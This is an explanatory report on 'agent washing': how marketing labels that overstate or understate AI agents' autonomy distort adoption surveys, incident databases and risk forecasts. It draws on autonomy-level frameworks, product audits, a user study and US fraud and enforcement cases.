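# How inflated labels for AI autonomy distort risk forecasts and incident statistics

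## What counts as an AI agent, and how a product name ends up in a statistic

An AI agent is a computer system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal someone has set, acting through other software (its "tools") over several steps. It might search the web, fill in forms, send messages or run code. Large technology companies began selling products under this name in the second half of 2024. Since then, researchers, officials and forecasters have tried to count AI agents, record the harm they cause and estimate how much more they will cause.

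Many of these counts start from the names that sellers give their products. Those names are often inflated labels, meaning that they imply more autonomy than the system exercises in use. Autonomy here means how much a system does between the points at which a human gets involved. Tom Coshow, an analyst at the market research firm Gartner, told the Wall Street Journal that many of the products companies call agents are really chatbots and assistants (Bousquette, *Everyone's talking about AI agents. Barely anyone knows what they are*). Inflated labels often make AI agents look less dangerous than they are.

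### From script to agent

Suppose a household's boiler keeps losing pressure. A heating app that sends a text message whenever the pressure drops below a set value is scripted automation, because a programmer decided every step in advance. A chatbot can explain why boilers lose pressure but leaves everything else to the householder. An assistant that asks for approval drafts a message to a heating engineer and sends it only when someone presses "send". An agent takes an instruction such as "get this fixed by Friday for under £200", then looks up engineers, writes to several, reads the replies, rejects the one who is too expensive and books a visit. If the engineer cancels, it books another. After each action, it checks the result and uses it to choose the next action, until the job is done.

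*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems by how much of the program's course the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text, which has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between branches that a human wrote. At the third, it picks a tool and chooses the tool's inputs. A "multi-step agent" also decides whether to continue and what to do next, and a "fully autonomous agent" writes and runs new code. The paper also notes that people in the field use "agent" for all sorts of systems, including those that answer a single prompt and stop.

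The assistant with the "send" button has no fixed place on this ladder because Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by what happens inside the program, not by whether a user must approve its actions. A system that writes new code but waits for a programmer to press "run" would rank near the top for writing code, even though a human checks each action.

### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) focus instead on what remains for the user to do. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and they name five levels after the user's role. Their running example is a research report on the economic impact of generative AI, but the boiler example works too.

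At level 1 the user is an operator. The householder runs the search and decides whom to call, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reviews on request and drafts an email. Feng and colleagues put "copilot" products at this level. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent proposes a plan, the householder edits it, and they divide the work. The agent might collect quotes while the householder rings the landlord about who pays, and the householder can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for preferences as it goes, such as whether a morning visit is worth another £40. The householder can answer and request changes but can no longer do the work directly.

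At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent chooses the engineer and the time slot, and consults the householder only when it gets stuck or needs approval, for example to pay the deposit. At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent books, pays and rebooks, and the householder can read a log of what it did and has an emergency off-switch.

Agents at both ends of this scale ask for the user's approval. A level 1 agent carries out its suggestions only after the user agrees to them, while a level 4 agent asks for agreement to a handful of consequential actions and takes the rest without asking. "A human approves its actions" is true of both, so anyone who classifies systems from their marketing pages will have trouble telling them apart.

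Autonomy is different from capability, which is how well a system performs, because the same model and tools can be used at all five levels. A developer can give a very capable agent little autonomy by making it consult its user before each action. Feng and colleagues describe the opposite case, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. So we cannot infer from a jump in benchmark scores that more systems are running unsupervised, or from a cautious design that the model is weak.

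Measuring autonomy is harder than defining it. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a tester first runs the agent alone and then adds a little more human help each round until the agent passes. The level of help at which it passes sets its autonomy level. This seems to make the rating depend on capability again, because the test measures how little help an agent needs rather than how much it gets in use. An agent that passes alone would rate as level 5 even if its developer ships it with an approval step before every action.

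A higher autonomy level doesn't always mean more risk either. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that can do so once its user clicks "approve", and judge their risks to be similar. They also worry that bored users will approve whatever appears on the screen.

### How far the definitions diverge

People have long argued over the word "agent". *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a paper on agency law and AI, quotes the judge Lord Herschell in 1897: "No word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the term's use in artificial intelligence to a 1973 paper on a model of computing built from "actors". By 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings were warning that it might become a "noise term". Bent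 proposes that a system should count as an agent only if it changes its environment in a lasting and observable way, pursues goals through multi-step planning, and keeps track of the state of its surroundings from one interaction to the next. Basic chatbots would not count as agents under this definition because they fail the first requirement.

A September 2026 survey, *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), shows that the definition is still largely unsettled. It compares a 2026 textbook, which describes agents as "intelligent software entities" that perceive, decide and optimise networks, with a research article from the same year in which agents complete specific tasks and communicate with other agents. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process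 and tool use. A product could meet either company's definition and fail the other's. For example, a fixed script that renews a subscription meets OpenAI's definition because it accomplishes a task independently, but fails Anthropic's because no language model directs it.

The survey also lays out four autonomy scales, which do not even rank the same thing.

| Scale | What it ranks | Lowest step | Highest step |
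|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How many tasks the system performs alone | One automated task | All tasks, without oversight |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role towards the user | Tool | Agent |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role towards the AI | Operator | Observer |
| OECD | Who decides whether an action goes ahead | A human, on the system's recommendation | The system, with no human involved |

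Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their scale from the levels that engineers use for driving automation. The second and third rows matter most for counting. Morris and colleagues use "agent" only for the top step of their scale, and Lassiter and Bent note that most AI agents are not fully autonomous and so would not reach it. Feng and colleagues treat every step as an agent, including a copilot that completes a line of code. Someone honestly counting the agents among a thousand products could find almost none with the Morris scale and almost a thousand with the Feng scale.

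Sources also define "agentic AI" differently. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally reserves the term for systems of several co-ordinated agents, which makes it narrower than "AI agent". Debevoise's *Agent Washing* (2026), a law firm's briefing on securities disclosure, treats it as the broader category, which includes single agents.

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compare eleven regulatory and policy frameworks with the technical documentation of six AI developers, and call the idea of graded autonomy a fallacy. They argue that a system either produces one output and stops, or runs in a loop with tools and acts on what it finds, and that the difference is structural. They have a point about where agents begin, since a chatbot can't book a plumber, for example, unless its structure changes. But among systems that do run in a loop, it still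 matters whether a person sees each action before it happens, and Osmond and Jego themselves use numbered levels when they discuss which agents the rules miss. A count of agents should therefore use the loop to decide which systems to include, but judging risk also requires knowing what the user does.

### Agent washing

Agent washing is the practice of selling chatbots, assistants or scripted automation as AI agents. The trade publication ITPro credits Gartner with the name. The "washing" comes from "greenwashing", which Reicin, who heads an American self-regulatory body for business, traces to a 1986 essay by the environmentalist Jay Westerveld. The essay was about hotels that urged guests to reuse their towels "to save the environment" but neglected larger measures. "AI washing", for exaggerated claims about artificial intelligence in general, came later, and agent washing is a special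 case of it.

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) defined agent-washing as the rebranding of existing products, such as assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed office routines), "without substantial agentic capabilities". IT Brew's *How to shop for software in the era of agent-washing* (2025) reported that Gartner was calling the practice "commonplace" by November. In May 2026, Gartner (2026) was still warning about it, this time among sellers of supply chain planning software.

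Debevoise's wider definition also covers companies that overstate how independently or reliably a real agent works, and companies that play down the risks of their agents. In an example similar to the "send" button, the firm says a company should not market an agent as autonomous execution if the agent needs approval before it contacts anyone outside the company.

A company can inflate a label without meaning to mislead anyone, though. Bousquette describes the first "AI agent" at the bank Capital One, a concierge on car dealers' websites that answers questions about the cars in stock and schedules test drives. It might feel like any chatbot to a customer, but Coshow accepts it as an agent because a language model decides what to show and the system can take an action by booking test drives. Bent would also require it to plan over several steps and remember its surroundings between interactions,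 and the description does not make clear whether it does. The label may therefore be correct under Coshow's definition but inflated under Bent's.

### The route from product to forecast

After its 2024 Dreamforce conference, the software company Salesforce announced that customers had built "more than 10,000 autonomous agents" there. According to the announcement, customers described a use case to an app, which turned it into an "AI agent prototype" within minutes (three, in one case), and they took the prototype home to experiment with. The number may well be accurate as a count of prototypes, but it doesn't show how many went on to do any work, with or without supervision.

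Journalists then have to describe these products. IT Brew's *Analysts see promise in arrival of AI agents* (2025) modestly described the launches by Microsoft, Salesforce and Google as "AI assistants that perform specific tasks". A Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025), says Salesforce and Oracle are embracing "systems that can autonomously complete goals and take action", and relays Gartner's warning about agent washing in the next paragraph. Journalists also change the figures. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors are real. ITPro's article turned these into 130 products, and Marr (2025), in *What Is AI Agent Washing And Why Is It A Risk*, presented them as the ones left from thousands of products "tested". Gartner's announcement calls the figure an estimate and mentions no tests.

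A survey respondent who has read such coverage, and whose employer has bought a product labelled an "agent", will reasonably tick "agents". Other organisations can then cite the survey's results. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) reviews existing definitions and presents data on uptake. The OECD's summary of the report illustrates that uptake with a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which nearly half of respondents use AI agents or plan to. Those respondents relied on their own understanding of "agent" rather than the OECD's definition. The figure also includes people who only plan to use agents.

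Incident databases collect reports of events in which an AI system caused harm or, in some databases, could have. An editor who works from press reports sees the product's name and the damage, but seldom learns how many actions a human approved beforehand. If the headline includes "AI agent", the editor will probably tag the incident as involving an agent.

Forecasters then extrapolate from these counts. In August 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that up to 40% of enterprise applications would include "task-specific AI agents" by 2026, up from less than 5%. Two months earlier it had predicted that 33% would include "agentic AI" by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. These forecasts are hard to reconcile if they measure the same thing, because the August figure is higher and arrives two years sooner. The most likely explanation is that the two labels cover different products. In the August forecast,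 an assistant becomes an agent once it specialises in a task, which is a much lower bar than pursuing a goal without supervision.

### Two places for the error

A risk rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure, meaning the number of systems, users or actions among which incidents could occur. An inflated label can distort either number, with different effects.

Suppose 1,000 systems are labelled "agents", but only 200 are agents and the other 800 are chatbots and scripts. In one year there are 20 incidents, all involving the 200 agents. Dividing by all 1,000 systems gives an incident rate of 2%, while dividing by the 200 agents gives 10%. Counting the mislabelled products makes agents look five times safer than they are, because it adds systems but no incidents.

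That result assumes that all 20 "agent" incidents in the database involved real agents. If 16 of them involved chatbots from the group of 800, the remaining four give a rate of 4 in 200, or 2%, which happens to match the rate calculated from labels. If all 20 involved chatbots, the true rate is zero. The published 2% is therefore compatible with any true rate from zero to 10%, and finding the true rate requires checking the incident records as well as the product list.

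Forecasts need a count of systems as well as an incident rate, so false labels can distort them in a second way. In the first version of the example, all 20 incidents occurred among the 200 agents. If the number of labelled systems grows to 4,000 the next year while real agents grow only to 300, a forecaster who applies the 2% rate to all 4,000 systems will expect 80 incidents, but the 300 agents, at 10%, will produce 30. The forecaster will have underestimated the risk per agent and overestimated the total number of incidents. If agents had remained one in five of the labelled systems, there would have been 800 of them, and at 10% they would have produced the 80 incidents forecast. False labels therefore distort the forecast of total incidents only when their share changes, as it probably does when a word comes into fashion.

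### Labels that understate autonomy

So far, the error has been labelling systems as agents when they are not. This lowers precision, the share of labelled systems that are real agents, which is 20% in the invented case. Recall, the share of real agents that carry the label, can also be low. Suppose another 100 real agents are marketed as "assistants" and cause ten incidents, which the database files under chatbots. The incident rate among correctly labelled agents is still 10%, but the agent statistics now omit a third of all real agents and a third of the incidents they cause.

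A company that wants to avoid regulation or liability has reason to choose a name that makes its product look like a tool under human control. Osmond and Jego argue that some official definitions make this easy. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, reserves "agentic AI" for systems that co-ordinate several sub-agents. This excludes a single agent that plans and acts over many steps using a database, which Osmond and Jego call a de facto safe harbour. The supervisor's text is guidance, not law, so for now the safe harbour is mostly a future possibility.

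Debevoise sees a similar danger that companies may use agents in important work and tell investors they are more controlled and predictable than they are. Both sources establish a motive or an opportunity to understate autonomy, but neither documents a company that renamed an agent to escape a rule. Understatement can also be unintentional. A product that ships with an approval step is under human control by design, but if its users have stopped reading what they approve, it has more autonomy in practice than described.

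## What audits and court cases show about products sold as agents

The invented example assumed that 200 of the 1,000 labelled systems were agents. In the real market, someone has to check how many are. Gartner has published an estimate of how many sellers are genuine, two academic teams have gone through lists of products, and American regulators and prosecutors have looked closely at a handful of companies. None of them has produced an error rate for the whole market, but their work shows where labels go wrong and, for a few companies, suggests by how much.

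### Counting genuine sellers

Gartner's estimate that only about 130 of "thousands" of agentic AI vendors are real appears in one sentence of a June 2025 press release. Gartner does not list the 130 there, explain how it found them or give its criteria for "real". Its definition of agent washing suggests that a real vendor's product has "substantial agentic capabilities", but "substantial" is vague. The only sample in the release is 3,412 webinar attendees, who answered a question about their own organisations' investments, not about vendors.

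Even if the estimate is right, it is too imprecise to serve as an error rate. "Thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000, so the genuine share could be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.5%.

A bigger problem is that Gartner counts vendors, while a forecaster needs to know how many systems are in use. One vendor can sell both a real agent and a renamed chatbot, and some vendors have far more customers than others. Suppose there are 3,000 vendors, and the 130 genuine ones supply 90% of the labelled products in use. Nearly 96% of vendors would then be selling falsely labelled products, but only 10% of the products in use would carry a false label. If real agents cause all the incidents, the true risk per agent is about 1.1 times the rate calculated from labels. A forecaster who mistook Gartner's vendor share for a product share would multiply that rate by 23.

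Gartner's standard may also have changed. In the June release, its analyst Anushree Verma said current models lacked the "maturity and agency" to achieve complex business goals autonomously. Few sellers of any size could have passed that test. By August, Gartner required only task specialisation, although its example, a security system that scans network traffic and responds to threats, was more demanding than that. Many vendors that fail the June test might pass the August one. The estimate is also now a year and a half old, and sellers can put a better model behind a product without changing its name.

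### What the labelled products offer to do

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, collected 102 products from online directories, a Google Cloud list of business uses of AI, and web searches for "AI agents" and "LLM agents" (an LLM is a large language model). They included products that were aimed at ordinary users and that somebody had marketed or described as agents. The products did not have to behave like agents, because the researchers wanted to know how the industry uses the word.

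They sorted the products into three categories by what the marketing promised. "Orchestration" products operate other software on the user's behalf. "Creation" products make something finished, such as a slide deck or a website. "Insight" products do research and analysis and make recommendations. A product can belong to more than one category.

Of the 102 products, 98 were marketed as able to retrieve information. Far fewer were marketed as able to act in other software, with 36 advertised for automation and 18 for direct control of an interface. Some products may appear in both of those groups, so between 36 and 54 were marketed as able to operate other software. The remaining 48 to 66, roughly half to two-thirds of the collection, were not.

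Calling those products falsely labelled would be a mistake. Shome and colleagues place Perplexity Deep Research in their insight category and consider it clearly agentic, and a tool that builds a website may take many steps on its own. A product that advertises automation, meanwhile, may just run a fixed script. The researchers recorded the marketing claims but did not test all 102 products against them.

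The paper's appendix gives Netflix and Spotify's AI DJ as examples of agents that make recommendations. A system that picks the next song has no job to finish and nothing to book, buy or send, so it would fail nearly every definition of an agent in use. But it isn't clear that Netflix or Spotify inflated the label. The researchers accepted products that were "marketed or described" as agents, so the word may have come from a directory or from a cloud company listing its customers' projects. Gartner defines agent washing as something vendors do to their own products, but a count of labelled products can include labels the vendor didn't choose.

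The shares in this collection don't represent the market either. Shome and colleagues stopped searching once new products repeated uses they had already found. This works well for finding the range of uses, but it doesn't reliably show how common each one is. They also left out tools for programmers, such as the code editor Cursor. Agents probably do some of their longest unsupervised work in programming, so the collection may well contain too few real agents.

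### Screening 95 candidates

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, did require products to behave like agents, at least on paper. Their index documents 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Each had to meet four criteria of agency:

- Autonomy: the product can operate with minimal oversight and reaches at least level 2 (the user as collaborator) on Feng and colleagues' scale.
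- Goal complexity: it accepts a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
- Environmental interaction: it chooses its own tools and can change things on a computer as well as read them.
- Generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new, related tasks.

The index requires only modest autonomy. At level 2 the user still does part of the work, so a product's inclusion does not mean that it runs unsupervised.

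The team started with 95 candidates and ended with 30. Some of the other 65, or 68%, may still have been agents, because candidates had to meet other criteria too. Each needed some reach, which it could show through at least 10,000 online searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer with a recognised place in AI safety and transparency initiatives. It also had to be available to the public, usable without software engineering skills, and suitable for general tasks. An excellent agent from a small company could fail on reach alone, and one that a company used only internally could fail on availability.

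Staufer and colleagues also excluded narrow products such as GitHub Copilot, which only does coding. Their rules excluded developer toolkits and products that only analyse legal documents, and the candidates included examples of both, OpenAI's Agent SDK and the legal product Harvey. The team also merged some products from the same company into a single entry, which shortened the list without rejecting anything.

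The paper's appendix lists all 95 candidates but gives no reasons for individual exclusions, so readers can't tell from it how many failed on agency. Even that number would need careful interpretation, because generality is one of the four agency criteria, and a coding agent that works alone for hours could fail it just because it only does coding.

The candidates were also an unusual group. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to suggest products, and several of their prompts specified that these should be "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". They then compared the results with other lists, including a directory of more than 600 products. This is a sensible way to find real agents, but it probably excluded most of the renamed chatbots that a study of agent washing should count. Shome and colleagues' collection leans toward including such chatbots, because it accepted anything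 labeled an agent and left out programmers' tools.

The index also relies on information from sellers more than its screening suggests. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers, and ran no experiments on how the products behave. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30. Their method can catch a product whose name overstates what its documentation describes, but not if the documentation is also wrong.

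### Autonomy on paper and in use

For the products that did get in, Staufer and colleagues assigned autonomy levels on the same five-step scale. Most received a range.

| Product | Levels | What the level depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 2–4 | It needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout |
| Claude Code | 1–4 | It can act much like a chatbot in planning mode, or take several steps without asking if the user turns on automatic approval |
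| Perplexity Comet | 4–5 | It carries on by itself once the user has started it |
| HubSpot Breeze, during set-up | 1–3 | A person fills in templates and decides which actions need approval |
| HubSpot Breeze, after deployment | 5 | A change in the data or another event can start it automatically |

Breeze, a tool for building business agents, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. Two companies could both truthfully report that they use Breeze agents, one with an employee checking every action and the other with nobody watching, so the product name can reveal little about human oversight. Six of the 30 products in the index are business platforms whose deployed agents, triggered by events such as a new email, often work with no human involved during the task.

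These ratings also describe what a product can do more than what it usually does. For platforms where customers build their own agents, the team rated the most capable version a customer could easily set up. A business that keeps all the default approvals may be using a much less autonomous version.

Labels can also understate autonomy. Staufer and colleagues rate ordinary conversation within a single chat product as level 1 and a "deep research" mode in the same product as level 3 to 5. Correcting a count of agents by removing everything sold as a chatbot would therefore remove the deep research mode too.

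Watching people use an agent can show how often it gets stuck, which its manual does not. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people use Manus and OpenAI's Operator, two products the researchers considered real agents. OpenAI has since folded Operator into ChatGPT Agent. Most of the participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. Each had an hour-long session with two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

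The researchers had picked tasks they knew to be feasible, and participants generally completed them. Participants also liked the products. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, Operator averaged 89 for holiday planning and Manus 78. For making slides, Manus averaged 91 and Operator 70. Only 9 to 13 people rated each product on each task, so these differences are rough estimates, but they suggest that which agent seems better depends a good deal on the task.

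Participants had trouble handing work over to the agents. They did not know what the agents could do or how much detail to give them, and some would not give passwords to software they did not yet trust. The agents tended to proceed as if users wanted little involvement, which suited some people and annoyed others, and the important steps were hard to find in their progress logs. The agents were also poor at detecting their own failures.

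Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator often froze at these points without an error message, and many participants didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Some blamed their computer's settings. When Operator prompted people to take over and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves.

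An agent's autonomy in use depends partly on factors outside its design, such as how websites treat it and whether its user understands what it is asking for. The failure rate is not a reliable estimate for late 2026, since both products have had time to improve, but users' confusion about who was doing what may last longer. A user who cannot tell that an agent has stopped is also unlikely to report accurately how much it did alone, which affects any statistic that relies on users' reports.

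The study does not measure how often the label is false, because the researchers chose both products for being real agents. It also cannot separate the effect of the word "agent" from the effect of the software, because all the participants used agents and no comparison group used a chatbot. The researchers think novelty may explain part of the enthusiasm.

### People behind the software

An audit of public documents would miss a company that secretly employs people to do the software's work. American prosecutors allege that Nate, a shopping-app company founded around 2018, did this. The app came out before "AI agents" became fashionable, but its founder, Albert Saniger, promised what many companies selling agents promise now. He said that when a user found a pair of trainers and tapped "buy", AI would choose the size, enter the address and card details, and complete the purchase on any shop's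 website.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger told investors that the Nate app could "transact online without human intervention", apart from some unusual cases. The indictment alleges that the app automated "effectively zero percent" of purchases. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed them by hand. In the autumn of 2021, before the holiday rush, Saniger had engineers build simple bots to handle some orders, although he had told investors that Nate did not use bots.

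The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, brought a parallel civil case. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the SEC alleges that Saniger claimed automation rates above 90% and kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to complete the test purchases.

Nate allegedly had an internal "automation rate dashboard", which would have shown almost exactly what researchers on AI autonomy want to know. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told employees to keep the rate secret, so outsiders could not have learned it from the company's website.

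A case like this would distort both the incident count and the exposure count used to calculate a risk rate. Anyone measuring the exposure of autonomous shopping systems would have included Nate's purchases. If a contractor had typed the wrong address, the customer would have reported it as an AI's mistake, adding a human error to the incident count. The resulting rate could be too high or too low, depending on how many mistakes the contractors made.

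The charges date from April 2025, and the Justice Department stresses that the indictment's claims are allegations and that Saniger is presumed innocent. Any dataset that includes Nate's automation rate should therefore label it "alleged" unless a plea or verdict has established it.

The SEC's case against Presto Automation involved a smaller gap between claims and product. Presto sold Presto Voice, which takes customers' orders at restaurants. State of AI, an anonymous online tracker and so a weak source, reports that the SEC found Presto had failed to disclose that another company developed and owned the technology, and that people had to step in far more often than Presto's statements to investors suggested. Presto settled the case in January 2025 without a fine. The SEC's findings carry more weight than an unanswered accusation, but no court tested them at trial.

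Presto Voice was a real product, but it apparently needed a lot of human help. On paper, a system that takes orders by itself looks the same as one that needs an employee to correct every third item. To tell them apart, an auditor needs the intervention rate, which is the share of orders in which a person stepped in. Knowing only that people stepped in "far more often" than advertised is not enough to place the product on an autonomy scale.

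### An "AI agent" that could not make calls

Air AI sold business coaching and support services along with a "conversational AI" that it sometimes called Odin. According to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the company advertised "replacing existing or future sales representatives with AI agents" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). It claimed that Odin could hold long phone conversations with "infinite memory", "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications", and do a salesperson's work without needing to be "trained, managed, or motivated".

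The FTC alleged that the product, when customers could get it at all, often failed at basic functions such as placing calls to businesses, scheduling appointments and taking down email addresses. These failures suggest a lack of capability more than a hidden lack of autonomy. They still distort a count of agents, because a system that can't place a call is counted as an agent on sale but takes almost no actions that could cause harm.

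In March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with Air AI and its owners. It would ban them from selling business opportunities and require them to hand over $50,000 of the $18 million they would owe, with most of the debt suspended because they could not pay. The terms take effect once a federal judge in Arizona signs the order. The settlement would end the dispute without a trial on how well Odin worked.

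The charges also covered much more than the label. In its August 2025 complaint, the FTC accused Air AI of making false claims about how much customers would earn, promising refunds that it rarely paid, failing to provide required documents, and misrepresenting how its services performed. Some customers allegedly lost as much as $250,000. None of these charges depended on whether Odin met a definition of "agent", and Air AI would have faced much the same charges if it had sold Odin as a "phone assistant" with the same promises. In other cases the name itself can be at issue, as in California's case over what Tesla called its driver-assistance features.

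A jury has found an automation claim false in only one recent case, which concerns older conduct and does not mention AI. In August 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Japheth Dillman of wire fraud and conspiracy over a cryptocurrency fund called Block Bits Capital. According to the IRS's *Founder of cryptocurrency trading fund convicted of defrauding investors* (2026), Dillman and his associates raised nearly $1 million in 2017 and 2018 by telling investors that an automated trading tool, the "Autotrader", was complete and working, which Dillman knew was false. His sentencing is due on 8 December 2026.

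The firmest legal finding comes from a case with no AI label, while the most striking figure, Nate's automation rate of effectively zero, remains an allegation. The SEC's settlement with Presto and the FTC's with Air AI fall between the two. Anyone compiling examples of false autonomy should record the legal status of each, because a striking case is not necessarily a well-established one.

### How far the cases generalise

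Legal cases are also too few and too selective to show how common mislabelling is. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen FTC cases over exaggerated AI claims between 2024 and May 2026. The thirteenth was about a marketing tool called "Active Listening", not an agent. Air AI's settlement is the clearest official action of 2026 against a product sold as an "AI agent".

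Gartner could still be right about the thousands of doubtful vendors despite the small number of cases, because much agent washing is probably legal. A company that renames its chatbot an "agent" but accurately describes what it does has inflated a label without necessarily deceiving anyone. Regulators have limited staff and are likely to choose cases in which customers or investors lost a lot of money. These cases therefore tend to involve extreme gaps between claim and product, and a forecaster who treated Nate as typical would correct far too much for inflated labels.

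Labels also spread from seller to seller. Air AI sold licences to resell its services, so its description of Odin could reach customers through companies that had never built or tested anything. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that in several recent cases the FTC has charged both the companies that used deceptive marketing materials and the vendors that supplied them. Resale can also inflate vendor counts. If each reseller counts as a vendor of AI agents, a single faulty product can appear in the count dozens of times, which could be one reason an estimate of vendors runs into the thousands.

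### Who gains from the numbers

Sellers have a financial motive to promise autonomy. Nate raised more than $40 million from investors, partly through its claims about AI. In DLA Piper's count, seven of the last eight FTC cases involved marketing to other businesses. Autonomy appeals to businesses because it means spending less on wages, and Air AI explicitly offered to replace sales staff.

This evidence, though, is about whole sales pitches, and the word "agent" was only one part of them. Air AI's customers also heard that they could make their money back within days or months and would get a refund if they did not. Nate raised its money without relying on the word's current popularity. To isolate the label's effect, an experimenter would have to offer buyers the same product under different names and compare what they expect of it and what they will pay.

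The people who publish figures on mislabelling also have commercial interests. Gartner sells advice to both buyers and sellers of technology, and its June 2025 release directs readers to a conference and to a fuller report for clients. A warning that almost every vendor is fake makes independent advice look more valuable. The release also forecasts rapid growth in agentic AI, which is good news for sellers. Law firms that count AI-washing cases sell services to companies worried about facing one, although outsiders can check their counts against public filings.

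The two academic teams had no agents to sell, and they published enough detail for others to find the weaknesses in their samples. If Gartner published the 130 names and the test it used to select them, others could check its estimate.

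## What adoption surveys measure when they ask about agents

Counts of products on sale can't show how many organisations use agents, so forecasters turn to surveys. In April 2025, 79% of American executives surveyed by the consultancy PwC said their companies were adopting AI agents. That same spring, interviewers for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) telephoned 3,500 British businesses, and DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* put the share using "agentic AI" at about 1%. American companies may well have been ahead, but not by a factor of 79, so much of the gap must come from who answered and how they understood the terms.

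### A loose and a strict question for the same people

In a few surveys, the same respondents answer both a loose question and a strict one, so differences in who replied can't explain the gap between the two answers.

Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business applications in May and June 2025, all at organisations with at least 250 employees. 75% were piloting or deploying "some form of AI agents", or had already deployed them. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying "fully autonomous" agents, which Gartner defines as goal-driven tools that do not require human oversight.

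An organisation could count towards the strict question's 15% if it had only discussed an autonomous agent, but it needed at least a pilot to count towards the 75%. The share running an unsupervised agent was therefore at most 15%, and probably much lower.

The other 60% may still have been right to say they had agents. The phrase "some form of AI agents" covers a system that books a plumber but asks before paying the deposit, and most definitions of an agent would too. Gartner's figures show that few organisations let agents run unsupervised, but they don't show how many had bought a renamed chatbot.

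Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, a survey from March 2026, comes closer to that. It covers 740 executives at companies with at least 5,000 employees and $1 billion in annual revenue. About two-thirds of them are in North America and the rest are in Europe. ChapsVision, the company behind the report, sells agentic AI and data software.

According to the report, 51% of respondents had AI agents in production. Respondents also placed their most advanced system on a list of six types:

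- a chatbot that only gives information
- an "AI subject expert" that works from selected documents
- an assistant with broad access to company knowledge
- AI that follows a prescribed workflow
- a "true agent" that carries out tasks autonomously
- a group of agents that work together

After setting aside companies still investigating or piloting, Sinequa found that 24% had one of the last two types. Only 10% had the last type, which the report calls true agentic AI.

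At these rates, 51 of every 100 companies would report having an agent, and 24 would have one by Sinequa's definition. If all 24 said yes to the loose question, the other 27 yeses came from the 76 companies without a qualifying agent. About 36% of those 76 would then have reported an agent despite having none by that definition, and only 24 of the 51 yeses would be correct, a precision of 47%.

The 36% is the more useful number for a forecaster, and any correction to a survey total needs a figure like it. If the same rate held in a group of companies with no agents, a survey would still count 36% of them as having agents.

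### How firm is the 36%?

The report is inconsistent about what the 51% measures. The text describes it as the share of companies with agents in production, but a chart puts 25% of companies in "initial production", 36% at "scaling" and 15% at "mature". On those figures, 76% were in production, and the 51% covers only those at the scaling or mature stage. If 76% is the right figure for the loose question, then 52 of the 76 companies without a qualifying agent said yes, and the error rate is 68%.

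The report also found that 46% of companies at the scaling or mature stage had one of the two qualifying types. Since 46% of 51 is 23.5, which rounds to 24, the 24% probably leaves out companies in initial production. Few of those can have a qualifying agent, because only 29% of all respondents chose either type at any stage. Adding the missing five points to the 24 lowers the 68% only to 66%. The error rate is therefore about 36% for companies that claim scaled or mature use, and about two-thirds for those that claim any production use.

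The rate also depends on how "agent" is defined. About a quarter of the scaling and mature companies had AI that follows a prescribed workflow, which Sinequa does not count as an agent. A buyer might reasonably call such a system an agent if a language model handles each step. Counting those systems as agents reduces the rate from 36% to about 23%.

Nobody inspected the software for either question, so the 24% is self-reported too. Many respondents were also probably using a looser definition of an agent than Sinequa's, which requires tool use. When Sinequa asked which capabilities a system must have to be genuinely agentic, 55% named pursuing a goal and only 42% named using tools to act in other systems.

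However, the report's data don't support the level of confusion it claims. It states that only 13% of leaders can easily tell a real agent from a chatbot, but that figure comes from a question about how agent washing had affected their trust in AI. One answer combined "no impact" with being able to tell the difference, so an executive who could spot a fake but had grown warier of vendors had to choose another answer.

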